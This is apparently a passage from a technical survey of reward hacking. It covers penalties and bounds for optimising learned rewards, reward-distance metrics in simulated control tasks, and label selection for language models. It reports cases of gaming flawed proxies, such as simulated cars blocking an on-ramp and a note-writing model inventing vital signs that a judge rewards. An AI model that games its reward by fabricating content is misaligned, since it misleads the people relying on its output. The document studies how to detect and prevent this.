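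Let $v = \hat R - R$ be the error, and let $\bar v$ and $\sigma_v$ be its mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. Both visitation distributions sum to one, so subtracting $\bar v$ from the error does not change the difference between its two means:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[v] - \mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[v] = \sum_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi - d^{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{d^{\text{ref}}}}\cdot\sqrt{d^{\text{ref}}}\,(v - \bar v) \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2}\;\sigma_v.$$

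The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The first factor has squared length $\chi^2$ and the second has squared length $\sigma_v^2$.

For the greedy policy in the three-answer example, $\chi^2 = 1/0.01 - 1 = 99$. The error's standard deviation is $2.1\sqrt{0.01\times 0.99} = 0.209$, so the bound is $9.95 \times 0.209 = 2.079$. The mean error rises from 0.021 to 2.1, an increase of 2.079, so no smaller bound is possible in this case.

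The inequality guarantees that, relative to the reference policy, the true reward per step of discounted time improves by at least the improvement in learned reward minus a penalty of $\sqrt{\chi^2}\,\sigma_v$. A developer can maximise this difference instead of the learned reward alone. In the example, the difference is largest when the policy answers A about 98% of the time and C about 2%. The learned reward then rises by 0.196 and the penalty is 0.167, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.029. The true reward actually improves by 0.175.

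The guarantee depends on $\sigma_v$, which a developer must estimate from labelled samples. A sample that misses C would give an estimate of zero. The guarantee is also relative to the reference policy, so if that policy is poor, the result may be far from optimal. If the reference policy never gives the best answer, $\chi^2$ is infinite for any policy that does.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

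A related guarantee starts from the correlation between the two rewards instead of the error. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on an earlier definition of reward hacking. The learned reward is an $r$-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward, over the pairs that the reference policy visits, is $r > 0$. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy. The three-answer example meets this definition, since the correlation is 0.73 and the greedy policy's true reward is −1, compared with 0.785 for the reference policy.

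This definition sets a lower standard than regret. A policy that beats a weak reference policy does not count as hacking, even if much better policies exist.

Let $z$ be the improvement in learned reward divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy, and let $\sigma_R$ be the standard deviation of the true reward. Once both rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, subtracting $r$ times the true reward from the learned one leaves a remainder with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz step to this remainder gives

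$$\text{true improvement} \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma_R}{r}\Big(z - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO) maximises a rescaled version of the right-hand side. Its penalty is weaker when the correlation is higher.

ORPO compares visitation distributions, whereas most training methods compare the probabilities of actions in each state. The difference is large in long tasks. Suppose an agent can make an irreversible mistake at any step, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference policy and 1 in 100 under the new policy, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The policies differ by only about one percentage point at each step, but the share of discounted time spent after the mistake rises from 1% to 50%. For a language model that gives one answer to one prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent.

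The ORPO experiments covered traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and language-model training. In all four, optimising the proxy without a penalty gave a lower true reward than the reference policy, while adding a $\chi^2$ penalty on visitation gave a higher one. In the insulin task, the reference policy scored about −73,000, unpenalised training −599,000 and ORPO −48,000. Penalties on action probabilities did not beat the reference policy there. In the language-model test, which used a larger reward model in place of the true reward, the reference policy scored 16.4, unpenalised training 9.2 and the $\chi^2$ penalty 16.9. These results use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer could not normally observe.

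Liu, Sun and Zheng use the same information to derive a stronger bound. They consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy, and choose the policy that does best under the worst of them. Each such reward, once standardised, is $r$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times some function uncorrelated with the proxy. The policy's shift away from the data, which has length $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, likewise splits into a part of length $z$ along the proxy and an uncorrelated remainder. The worst case puts the unknown function directly against the remainder, so

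$$\text{true improvement} \;\ge\; \sigma_R\Big(r z - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - z^2}\Big).$$

The table applies the three bounds to the three-answer example.

| Policy | Change in learned reward | Change in true reward | Bound from $\sigma_v$ | ORPO bound | Robust bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | +0.294 | −1.785 | −1.785 | −2.340 | −1.785 |
| 98% A, 2% C | +0.196 | +0.175 | +0.029 | +0.104 | +0.175 |

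The robust bound is exact in both rows because, with only three answers, just two reward functions have the required mean, spread and correlation, and the true reward happens to be the worse one for both policies. In a large problem, the worst case may be a reward that nobody would plausibly want. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the policy too cautious, and offer a version that considers only weighted sums of known features. That version gave better worst-case results when the features were right, but performed less well when the true reward included features that were missing in training.

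In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the robust method had better worst-case returns than ORPO and competitive true rewards. Those comparisons depend on an assumed $r$. The team tried several values, chose the one with the best worst-case return, and notes that there is no principled way to choose it yet.

Neither theorem covers a policy that visits pairs the reference policy never visits, since the true reward could be anything there. A correctly estimated $\chi^2$ would be infinite for such a policy, but a neural network estimates the visitation ratios, and it can be wrong. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO policies did visit such pairs, mainly because this network had too little training. They reported the time spent on these pairs separately and excluded the affected trajectories when calculating worst-case returns, so the worst-case figures omit the behaviour that has no guarantee.

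### Why a KL penalty can fail

The earlier language-model examples used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the penalty, as is usual in practice. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the reference probability. If a policy always gives the same answer, and that answer has reference probability $p$, the KL divergence is $\log(1/p)$ and $\chi^2$ is $1/p - 1$. When $p$ is one in a million, the KL divergence is 13.8 and $\chi^2$ is about a million.

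The difference matters because an error of size $b$ on that answer has a standard deviation of about $b\sqrt p$. As the answer becomes rarer, $\sigma_v$ shrinks, but $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ grows at the same rate, so their product stays near $b$. The KL divergence grows far too slowly to offset the shrinking $\sigma_v$.

In the three-answer example, when C is made 10,000 times rarer, the strength of the KL penalty at which C makes up half of all answers falls only to about a third of its original value. With a penalty on half of $\chi^2$, that strength falls by a factor of 10,000, from 0.002 to 0.0000002.

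Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome of optimising a learned reward under a KL penalty can depend on how quickly large errors in that reward become rare. If the error is light-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare at least exponentially fast, the true reward of optimal policies grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high learned reward with no more true reward than the base model.

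For a heavy-tailed example, suppose the chance of an error above $b$ is $1/b^3$. A policy copies the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise gives answers with errors above 10,000, which have a total probability of $10^{-12}$ under the reference policy. Its average learned reward rises by at least about 100, but its KL divergence is only 0.22. If it gives answers with errors above a million 0.1% of the time instead, the learned reward rises by at least about 1,000 and the KL divergence falls to 0.03. Choosing ever larger errors less and less often can make the average learned reward arbitrarily large with almost no KL divergence, while nearly all the answers stay the same.

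If the errors followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, raising their average by 100 would require a KL divergence of at least 5,000. A $\chi^2$ penalty also prevents the exploit in the heavy-tailed case. For the first policy above, $\sqrt{\chi^2}\,\sigma_v$ is about 8,700, far more than the gain in learned reward.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, so this failure may be uncommon today. They warn that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed. However, light-tailed error does not guarantee safety at every penalty strength. In the three-answer example, no error exceeds 2.1, but a weak KL penalty still leads to answer C.

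### Choosing the best of N answers

A developer can also use $\hat R$ without training the policy, through best-of-$N$ selection, which samples $N$ answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. This limits the shift, because it cannot make any answer more than $N$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. If $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error under the reference policy, the mean absolute error on selected answers is therefore at most $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$.

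A larger $N$ makes it more likely that the samples include a good answer, but also that they include an overrated one. In the three-answer example, the average true reward rises from 0.785 with one sample to 0.911 with three, then falls to 0.703 with 16 and −0.268 with 100.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds the regret of best-of-$N$ against any comparison policy $\pi$ by two terms. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these are $\bar C_\pi/N$, for the risk of missing good answers, and $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$, for the risk of picking overrated ones. Choosing $N$ to balance them gives a regret of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. The paper also proves that best-of-$N$ can do no better for some problems. But if every answer's coverage ratio under $\pi$ is bounded, a well-chosen $N$ achieves a regret proportional to $\varepsilon$, up to a logarithm. With $\varepsilon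 = 0.001$, $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is ten times $\varepsilon$.

Their alternative separates the number of samples from the degree of caution. It draws $N$ answers but accepts each one with a probability chosen so that the final answer follows, approximately, the distribution

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\Big\{0,\frac{\hat R(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the exact solution for a penalty of $\beta$ times half of $\chi^2$. An answer's weight grows in proportion to its learned reward, whereas a KL penalty makes it grow exponentially. Extra samples make the approximation more accurate but do not make the choice greedier.

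With the right $\beta$, the regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\bar C_\pi}\,\varepsilon$. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a regret below $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ when all we know about the comparison policy's average coverage ratio is that it is at most $C$, for any $C$ of at least 16. A better method could therefore improve only the constant. In the three-answer example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.21 and $\bar C_\pi$ for always answering A is 1.67, so the theorem's $\beta$ is about 0.16. The resulting policy gives answer A about 98% of the time and answer C about 2%, with a true reward of 0.955, however many samples it draws.

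The developer rarely knows $\varepsilon$ or $\bar C_\pi$ for a given prompt, so they have to tune $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.001 or less in the example, the policy always gives C. The guarantee is also weak if the reference policy very rarely gives good answers, because $\bar C_\pi$ is then large. Drawing more samples cannot fix this, because the limit comes from errors in $\hat R$.

### Wrong rewards and safe data

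Pessimism can produce good behaviour even when the reward labels are useless. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied methods that learn from a fixed dataset without trying new actions. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. In the hopper task, where a simulated one-legged robot should move forward without falling, the resulting policies often outperformed the policy that had collected the data, and some outperformed policies trained on the true rewards.

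A pessimistic method assumes the worst about states that the data do not contain, so it maximises return mainly by staying in states that they do contain. In the hopper data, trajectories end when the robot falls, so the robot must stay upright to avoid unknown states.

Suppose a method assigns a value of −200 to the unknown future after a fall, with $\gamma = 0.99$. If all rewards are zero, falling after 50 steps has a value of −121 at the start, falling after 200 steps has a value of −27, and never falling has a value of 0. Now suppose the true reward for each step upright is 1, but the labels are reversed and give −1. Staying upright forever then has a value of −100, but falling after 50 steps has a value of −160, so the policy still stays upright. If the method assigned only −50 to the unknown future, falling would have the higher value, so the method has to be pessimistic enough to outweigh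 the wrong labels.

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately maximises the labelled reward among policies that stay within the data in the long run. If all such policies are nearly optimal for the true reward, the labels hardly matter. They also prove that if the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability, whatever the labels.

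The data need not come from experts. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a key and avoid lava. The data came from poor behaviour, but trajectories that touched the lava ended early. A pessimistic method reached the key with all three kinds of wrong reward, while a policy that imitated the data failed.

Wider coverage can increase regret in this setting. If the data in the three-answer example cover only A and B, and pessimism rules out C, the worst outcome is B, with a regret of 0.5, even when the labels are reversed. Adding examples of C with reversed labels makes C the top choice and raises the regret to 2. With correct labels, extra examples could only help, because they might reveal a better answer.

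The experiments, which trained about 16,000 agents, are consistent with this. Wrong rewards did little harm on several datasets where longer trajectories were also better. On datasets that mixed many kinds of behaviour, policies trained on wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained on true rewards. In halfcheetah, a running task where every trajectory has the same length, wrong rewards mostly gave results no better than imitation. The harm did not appear with data from near-optimal policies, where staying within the data is enough to perform well.

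Someone still has to decide which data are safe. In one set of tests, Li and colleagues removed every transition that the benchmark marked as costly, then applied standard pessimistic methods. The agents generally incurred low costs, except in one group of tasks. Deciding what to exclude is simpler than specifying a reward that is right everywhere, but a mistake in that decision removes the guarantee. Even a correct reward may not produce the right behaviour if the remaining data favour the wrong behaviour.

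## Experiments in simulated control tasks

In a simulated control task, researchers write the true reward themselves and use it to generate the labels or demonstrations for reward learning. They can then measure regret by training one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and comparing their true returns. This is rarely possible with language models, because nobody can write down the true reward for a helpful answer. However, the tasks are small, typically steering a point around a wall or moving a robot arm, and the reward models in the first experiment below have only two hidden layers of 32 units. Such experiments can show that a failure happens and which data lead to it, but not how often it happens in language models, which choose among far more actions.

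### Distances and returns in PointMaze

Gleave and colleagues tested whether EPIC, their distance that ignores shaping and scale, predicts how well a trained policy will do. Computing a distance can also be faster than training policies. In a very simple task, a rough version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies on the rewards would have taken over four hours.

In the main task, PointMaze, a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. The team learned a reward function for this task in four ways. Regression fits the reward to numerical scores for single transitions, and preference learning fits it to choices between five-step segments. The other two methods are versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward function to score an expert's behaviour above a policy's while the policy learns to raise its own score. In one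 version the reward depends only on the state, and in the other it also depends on the action.

The team measured each reward's distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions: transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture that switches between them with probability 0.05 at each step. They then trained policies on each reward with nine random seeds, in the original maze and in a second maze with the wall moved. The second maze matters because a wrong reward can still produce the right behaviour in one environment.

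The table gives distances multiplied by 1,000, and the same scale applies to every EPIC and DARD distance below.

| Reward | Random data | Expert data | Mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
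| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The true reward is not at exactly zero distance from itself because the calculation uses samples.

The two rewards with small distances trained good policies, and the two with large distances trained bad ones. Distance is of little use for ranking the two rewards that trained good policies. The preference reward is two to three times as far from the true reward as the regression reward is, but the returns of their policies in the original maze differ by less than the uncertainty in either. With the wall moved, the preference reward trained better policies than the true reward, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. No reward can be more accurate than the true one, so the preference reward was probably easier to optimise. A policy's return therefore depends on the training process as well as the reward.

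Two good rewards and two bad ones are weak evidence that regret rises gradually with distance. Gleave and colleagues also measured distance and regret repeatedly while the reward models were learning, and found that the two closely followed each other.

The choice of data made little difference to these results. Each learned reward's largest distance was between 1.2 and 1.8 times its smallest, and the ranking of the four rewards never changed. The other distances that Gleave and colleagues tested varied much more with the data. For the regression reward, the distance to the nearest equivalent reward was over 100 times as large under expert data as under the mixture, and the distance based on whole-episode returns was 37 times as large.

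EPIC gave a misleading ranking when coverage was very poor. With data from a random policy confined to a small square away from the goal, the regression reward had a distance of 705, while the AIRL reward that uses state and action had 558, although it trained far worse policies. Gleave and colleagues report that the EPIC ranking changed under only one of four deliberately bad distributions, but their figures show a second, milder change. The two AIRL rewards swap places when the data come from a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal.

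### The Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward by hand, called Mirage, to make the distances fail. It equals the true reward except near one state on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. A random policy seldom reaches that state, and an expert has no reason to go there.

| Reward | Random data | Expert data | Mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
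|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst AIRL reward, while policies trained on the regression reward did well. Yet under random data, the regression reward's distance from the true reward is 35.8, about twice Mirage's, so a developer who chose between the two by this distance would pick the wrong one. Under expert data, Mirage's distance is the same as the true reward's distance from itself, so the error can't be detected. It can be detected only under the mixture, because the expert's actions often take the point around the wall and the random actions then lead it away from the goal.

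This is the same hidden-error mechanism as in the constructed cases, but with a policy learned by trial and error instead of an exact optimum. The low returns imply that training found the state with the overestimated reward even though random exploration rarely reaches it, so the state's rarity in the data gave no protection.

Under random data, the estimate of Mirage's distance had one warning sign, a wide 95% interval. It runs from 3.49 to 35.2, whereas the regression reward's runs from 35.5 to 36.1. A few visits near the over-rewarded state probably account for most of Mirage's distance, so the estimate depends heavily on the sample. There is no such warning under expert data, where the whole interval lies below 0.1.

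Using a mixture of policies is sensible, but it won't expose every faulty reward. It worked here because the mixture could reach the state whose reward was too high, and a reward with errors in other states could pass the same test. The expert policy was also trained on the true reward, which a developer normally doesn't have, although human demonstrations might replace the expert. Gleave and colleagues point out that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including training a policy on it, gives information only about the transitions that occur during the test.

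The four learned rewards each had similar distances under all three kinds of data, so none had an error like Mirage's. This is mildly reassuring, but four rewards in one small maze are weak evidence of how common hidden errors are.

### Errors on transitions that cannot happen

EPIC can also give a large distance to a harmless reward. Wulfe and colleagues tested for this in two tasks by comparing EPIC with their own distance, DARD, which avoids most of the impossible transitions that EPIC uses. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm has to reach a target. They ran the whole procedure five times, from collecting data to training policies.

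The first reward tested was a shaped version of the true reward, with random noise replacing its values on impossible transitions. The noise cannot affect any policy, and policies trained on this reward did well. DARD gave it a distance of 0 from the true reward in both tasks, while EPIC gave it 642 in Bouncing Balls and 529 in Reacher under random data.

The learned rewards had similar problems. The table compares ordinary regression, regression on shuffled data that included impossible transitions, and preference learning. The true reward gave returns of 9.61 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher.

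| Task and reward | DARD, random data | DARD, expert data | EPIC, random data | EPIC, expert data | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls: regression | 28.4 | 12.7 | 690 | 613 | 12.0 |
| Balls: regression, shuffled | 12.3 | 9.63 | 14.4 | 6.20 | 11.9 |
| Balls: preferences | 110 | 60.0 | 697 | 650 | 10.8 |
| Reacher: regression | 49.7 | 184 | 182 | 175 | 82.3 |
| Reacher: regression, shuffled | 30.9 | 130 | 27.3 | 60.8 | 80.4 |
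| Reacher: preferences | 63.5 | 251 | 165 | 170 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, the EPIC distance between the true reward and the one learned by ordinary regression was almost as large as it would be for an uncorrelated reward, although the learned reward produced good policies. Once the training data included impossible transitions, the EPIC distance fell to 14.4 and the return hardly changed. The original errors were therefore mostly on transitions that no policy could make. Wulfe and colleagues chose input features for this task to make such errors likely, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how large it usually is.

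In Reacher, EPIC places the preference reward closer to the true reward than the regression reward is, although policies trained on the preference reward earned 33, compared with 82 for those trained on the regression reward. The difference in EPIC distance is within the variation between runs under expert data, but somewhat clearer under random data. DARD correctly places the regression reward closer under both kinds of data.

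DARD distances are comparable only if they use the same data, so these figures do not give a general safety threshold. In Reacher, a distance of 63.5 under random data was associated with a poor policy, while a distance of 184 under expert data was associated with a good one.

DARD did badly in PointMaze. It gave a regression reward a distance of 195 under random data and 480 under expert data, compared with 14.8 and 34.2 for EPIC. The true reward hardly changes from one step to the next, so when DARD subtracts the average reward of nearby transitions, much of what remains is noise in the reward model. Making each time step five times longer cut the DARD distances to 16.3 and 47.5. Wulfe and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the returns that Gleave and colleagues had reported for this task. They got −8.02 with the regression reward and −4.73 with the true reward, a much larger gap than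 in the earlier work.

To cover a wider range of rewards, Wulfe and colleagues generated 128 reward functions for Reacher by drawing random weights for the distance to the target, the size of the arm's movements and reaching the target. Smaller DARD distances from the true reward generally went with higher returns. Much of this correlation came from the weight on reaching the target, because a negative value taught the arm to stay away from it. Some rewards close to the true reward still led to low returns because they gave little reward before the arm reached the target, so the policies needed more training than they received.

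DARD can also miss differences between rewards when its transition model is learned from data. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts a collision because collisions are rare. Two rewards that differ only on collisions could then have a distance of zero, unless the comparison data include a collision.

### How closely distances follow regret

Skalse and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, without any reward learning. They generated random decision processes with 32 states and 4 actions, drew several random rewards for each, and calculated the regret from optimising one reward when another was the true one. They then tested how closely each of 223 measures correlated with regret across 49,152 pairs of rewards. The table gives the main results, and its last column is the squared correlation, the share of the variation in regret that a straight-line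 fit would explain.

| Distance | Correlation with regret | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 | 61% |
| DARD | 0.782 | 61% |
| STARC with a value function, $L_2$ norms | 0.856 | 73% |
| STARC with a value function, $L_1$ norms | 0.873 | 76% |

STARC's first step did better than EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations when the other two steps of the calculation stayed the same. Unlike EPIC's, it also removes differences that have no effect under the environment's dynamics. The choice of norm mattered too, and the correlation fell to 0.052 with EPIC's first step and norms that depend only on the largest entry.

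These correlations do not test the effect of rare data. Skalse and colleagues used uniform distributions over states and actions for EPIC and DARD, so no state or action was rare. A correlation over thousands of random pairs could also stay high even if a few pairs behaved like Mirage. Even the best distance in the table leaves about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained, which is too much for a safety guarantee.

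A second experiment shows how hard STARC can be to estimate when states are continuous. Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward in Reacher with four others, on a scale where the maximum distance is 2.

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| Same reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| Reward that adds a second, less valuable target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
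| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The distances are in the right order, but the first should be 0. Any strict threshold would reject that reward, although it is equivalent to the true one. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the first estimate is too high because it adds up absolute values, so noise can only increase it. That does not explain the error in the last row, where the distance should be 2. Independent noise in the two standardised rewards would pull every distance towards $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, which is consistent with both errors.

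### Training a new policy on the finished reward

The policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards in PointMaze had returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as training on the true reward. When Gleave and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on the finished rewards, the returns fell to −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were apparently adequate on the transitions that the first policies made but not on those that an untrained policy makes. This matters to a developer who wants to reuse a reward with a better training algorithm or a different agent.

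McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the same failure in preference learning. Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot must run. The method cycles through training a policy, comparing 50-step segments of its behaviour and refitting the reward. After 50 rounds and 2,000 comparisons, they froze the reward and trained new, randomly initialised policies on it. They varied how long the first policy trained between rounds, up to a total of 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each.

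Longer training improved the first policy but made the new policies worse. Every setting used the same number of comparisons, so the difference was in the segments being compared. In an example dataset from a run of 1 million steps, the segments covered the whole range of true reward. In one from a run of 8 million steps, nearly all the segments came from good behaviour. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on data from a longer run sees too few examples of the transition from bad to good behaviour to guide a new policy through it. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the data alone.

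The result fits the theory of partial coverage, in which data from a good policy can be enough if the method is pessimistic. The new policies in HalfCheetah optimised the learned reward without a pessimistic adjustment.

Unlike in some other tasks, training the first policy for longer did not make new policies perform worse in a 10-by-10 grid where the agent has to reach one corner. The EPIC distance from the true reward nevertheless began to rise after 400,000 steps, so a growing distance does not always mean worse behaviour.

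Another grid shows the effect of poor coverage more directly. Two rooms are joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The first policies mostly stayed there, so the data contained little about the outer room, where a single reward network sometimes gave very high scores by mistake. Across 20 seeds, some new policies did much better than the first ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When McKinney and colleagues used the average of five networks as the reward, every new policy did at least as well as the corresponding first policy. The first policies performed about the same with one network or five, so their returns did not reveal the problem.

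Averaging helps because a false peak in one network is unlikely to appear in all five. If the errors were independent, averaging five networks would reduce the typical error to $1/\sqrt5$, or about 45%, of a single network's. But averaging does not remove errors that the networks share, and it gives no guarantee. McKinney and colleagues note that the true reward in HalfCheetah is very simple, and caution that what works in small experiments may not work at a larger scale.

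### Collecting comparisons where the policy goes

If the errors that matter are those that a new policy finds, one remedy is to collect labels on that policy's behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does this for flawed hand-written rewards. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, and refits a correction to the reward. Where the original reward disagrees with a preference, the fit favours lowering the rejected trajectory's score over raising the preferred one's.

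The experiments covered simulations of highway traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and a small grid world, with preferences simulated from the true reward. The traffic reward, for example, increases with average speed, so self-driving cars learn to block an on-ramp to keep slower traffic from joining. Averaged over three seeds, the method matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks by the end of training, and its policies always outperformed the reference policy.

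One alternative also corrected the original reward, but it compared pairs of trajectories from the current policy, choosing those about which the reward model was most uncertain. It failed to learn a good correction even from many preferences. Comparisons with the reference policy were more informative because they showed a different way to behave. The method using these comparisons matched or beat the alternatives even when the reference policy was randomly initialised, so that policy did not have to be good.

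Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a guarantee for this way of collecting data. If the policy stops changing from one round to the next, the data already include comparisons between its trajectories and the reference policy's. If the fitted reward agrees with all of these comparisons, and the policy is optimal for that reward, people cannot have preferred any of the reference trajectories to the policy's, so the policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that preferences are noise-free, depend on how far each trajectory falls short of optimal behaviour, and cover every pair of trajectories. The experiments used noisy preferences based on total reward, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

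The repaired rewards mostly passed the retraining test. New policies trained on them with different random seeds reliably learned good behaviour. Training for longer gave the same or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, training for longer than during the repair eventually made the policy worse, so a reward that is safe at one level of optimisation can still fail at a higher one.

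## Experiments with language models and the choice of data to label

The proofs take the data distribution as given, but a developer who pays for labels can choose which answers people label. This choice matters most when a reward model's large errors are on answers that the starting model rarely gives.

Most of the experiments use a stand-in for the true reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual one, a "gold" reward model that is much larger than the reward models under test and labels the training data in place of people.

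### Envelope sampling

Dandapanthula and colleagues showed that ordinary labelling is slow to repair a reward with many rare faults, and they propose a better way to choose which answers to label. The developer starts with a judge, which is a cheap learned reward $\hat R$. The developer then draws answers from a labelling distribution $q$ and uses expert scores on them to turn $\hat R$ into a corrected reward $\hat R'$ before training the policy.

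The analysis assumes that training reaches the exact optimum under a KL penalty, with optimisation pressure $\beta$. Regret here is how far the true reward minus the KL penalty falls below the value that training on the true reward would achieve.

Let $v = \hat R' - R$ be the remaining error, and let $\pi_t$ be the policy trained on $\hat R' - tv$, so that $\pi_0$ comes from the corrected reward and $\pi_1$ from the true one. The regret is exactly

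$$\text{regret} = \beta\int_0^1 (1-t)\,\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_t}(v)\,dt.$$

The variance of the error under $\pi_t$ is at most its variance under $q$ times the largest ratio of $\pi_t$ to $q$. Since $1-t$ integrates to one half,

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\beta}{2}\;\max_{t,\,y}\frac{\pi_t(y)}{q(y)}\;\operatorname{Var}_q(v).$$

The middle term is a coverage factor. In the three-answer example with $\beta = 10$, no correction and $q = D$, the factor is 4.3 and the bound is 0.94, while the actual regret is 0.086.

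The coverage factor depends on the true reward, which the developer doesn't know. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that the true reward and the corrected reward both lie near the judge. Each may differ from $\hat R$ by a function whose standard deviation is at most $M$ under the judge-optimised policy (the policy trained on $\hat R$ as it stands), and whose values at any two answers differ by at most $S$. For each answer, they take the highest probability that training on any reward in this set could give it. If $p$ is the answer's probability under the judge-optimised policy, this maximum is

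$$e(y) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e^{-\beta\sigma(p)}}, \qquad \sigma(p) = \min\Big\{\frac{M}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},\, S\Big\}.$$

The envelope is the distribution proportional to $e(y)$. It has the smallest worst-case coverage factor of any labelling distribution. The argument is the same as for coverability, with $e(y)$ in place of the highest visitation.

If $M$ and $S$ are just large enough to include the true reward in the three-answer example, the envelope gives each answer almost exactly a third of the labels. Ten labels then have a 98% chance of including C, compared with 10% when they come from $D$.

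The envelope minimises the coverage factor, not the whole bound, because changing $q$ also changes the variance. In the example, the bound before any correction is about 15 with the envelope, far worse than 0.94, because C now has a third of the weight. The envelope is still the better choice because its labels soon remove the error on C. Dandapanthula and colleagues justify the envelope formally by replacing the variance with its largest possible value, $S^2$, which is the same for every $q$. They acknowledge that a developer usually cannot verify that the true reward is close to the judge.

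When $K$ bad outputs share a small total probability $\epsilon$, finding them all takes on the order of $(K/\epsilon)\log K$ labels from the starting model. Sampling from the envelope reduces this to the order of $K\log K$ if the optimisation pressure is high enough. With 100 bad outputs and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a 95% chance of labelling every one takes about 76,000 labels from the starting model and at most about 1,500 from the envelope. No labelling distribution can improve on the order of $K\log K$, because finding all 100 would take about 520 draws on average even when drawing only from the bad outputs.

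These counts come from a model in which every rare output is bad. The envelope cannot distinguish harmless rare outputs from harmful ones, so it uses labels on both. In simulations with four bad outputs, it removed over 90% of the regret within 16 labels when there were five outputs in total, but needed up to 64 labels when there were 17. A language model has a huge number of harmless rare answers, so the method needs each label to correct many similar answers.

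Sampling from the envelope can also take a lot of computation. One method draws answers from the judge-optimised model and accepts rarer ones more often. In one of the five-output simulations, it would need about 240,000 draws for each accepted answer. Training a model to produce the envelope directly worked in small problems where the researchers could list every output, but they have not demonstrated it at scale for language models.

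### Invented vital signs in clinical notes

The main experiment uses transcripts of doctors' visits. A model with 4 billion parameters writes a clinical note from each transcript, and a model with 8 billion parameters judges whether the note covers nine required elements, such as vital signs and a treatment plan. The judge rewards notes that contain plausible but invented readings. For example, it gave full marks to a note that listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a pulse of 72 and three other invented readings, when the doctor had said only that the vital signs looked normal.

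Dandapanthula and colleagues used a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, in place of physicians. For each of three seeds, this model labelled eight notes, which came either from the starting model or from the envelope. Another model then rewrote the judge's scoring rules to fix the disagreements that the labels revealed. The table gives the results after 128 training updates.

| | Untrained model | Labels from starting model | Labels from envelope |
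|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
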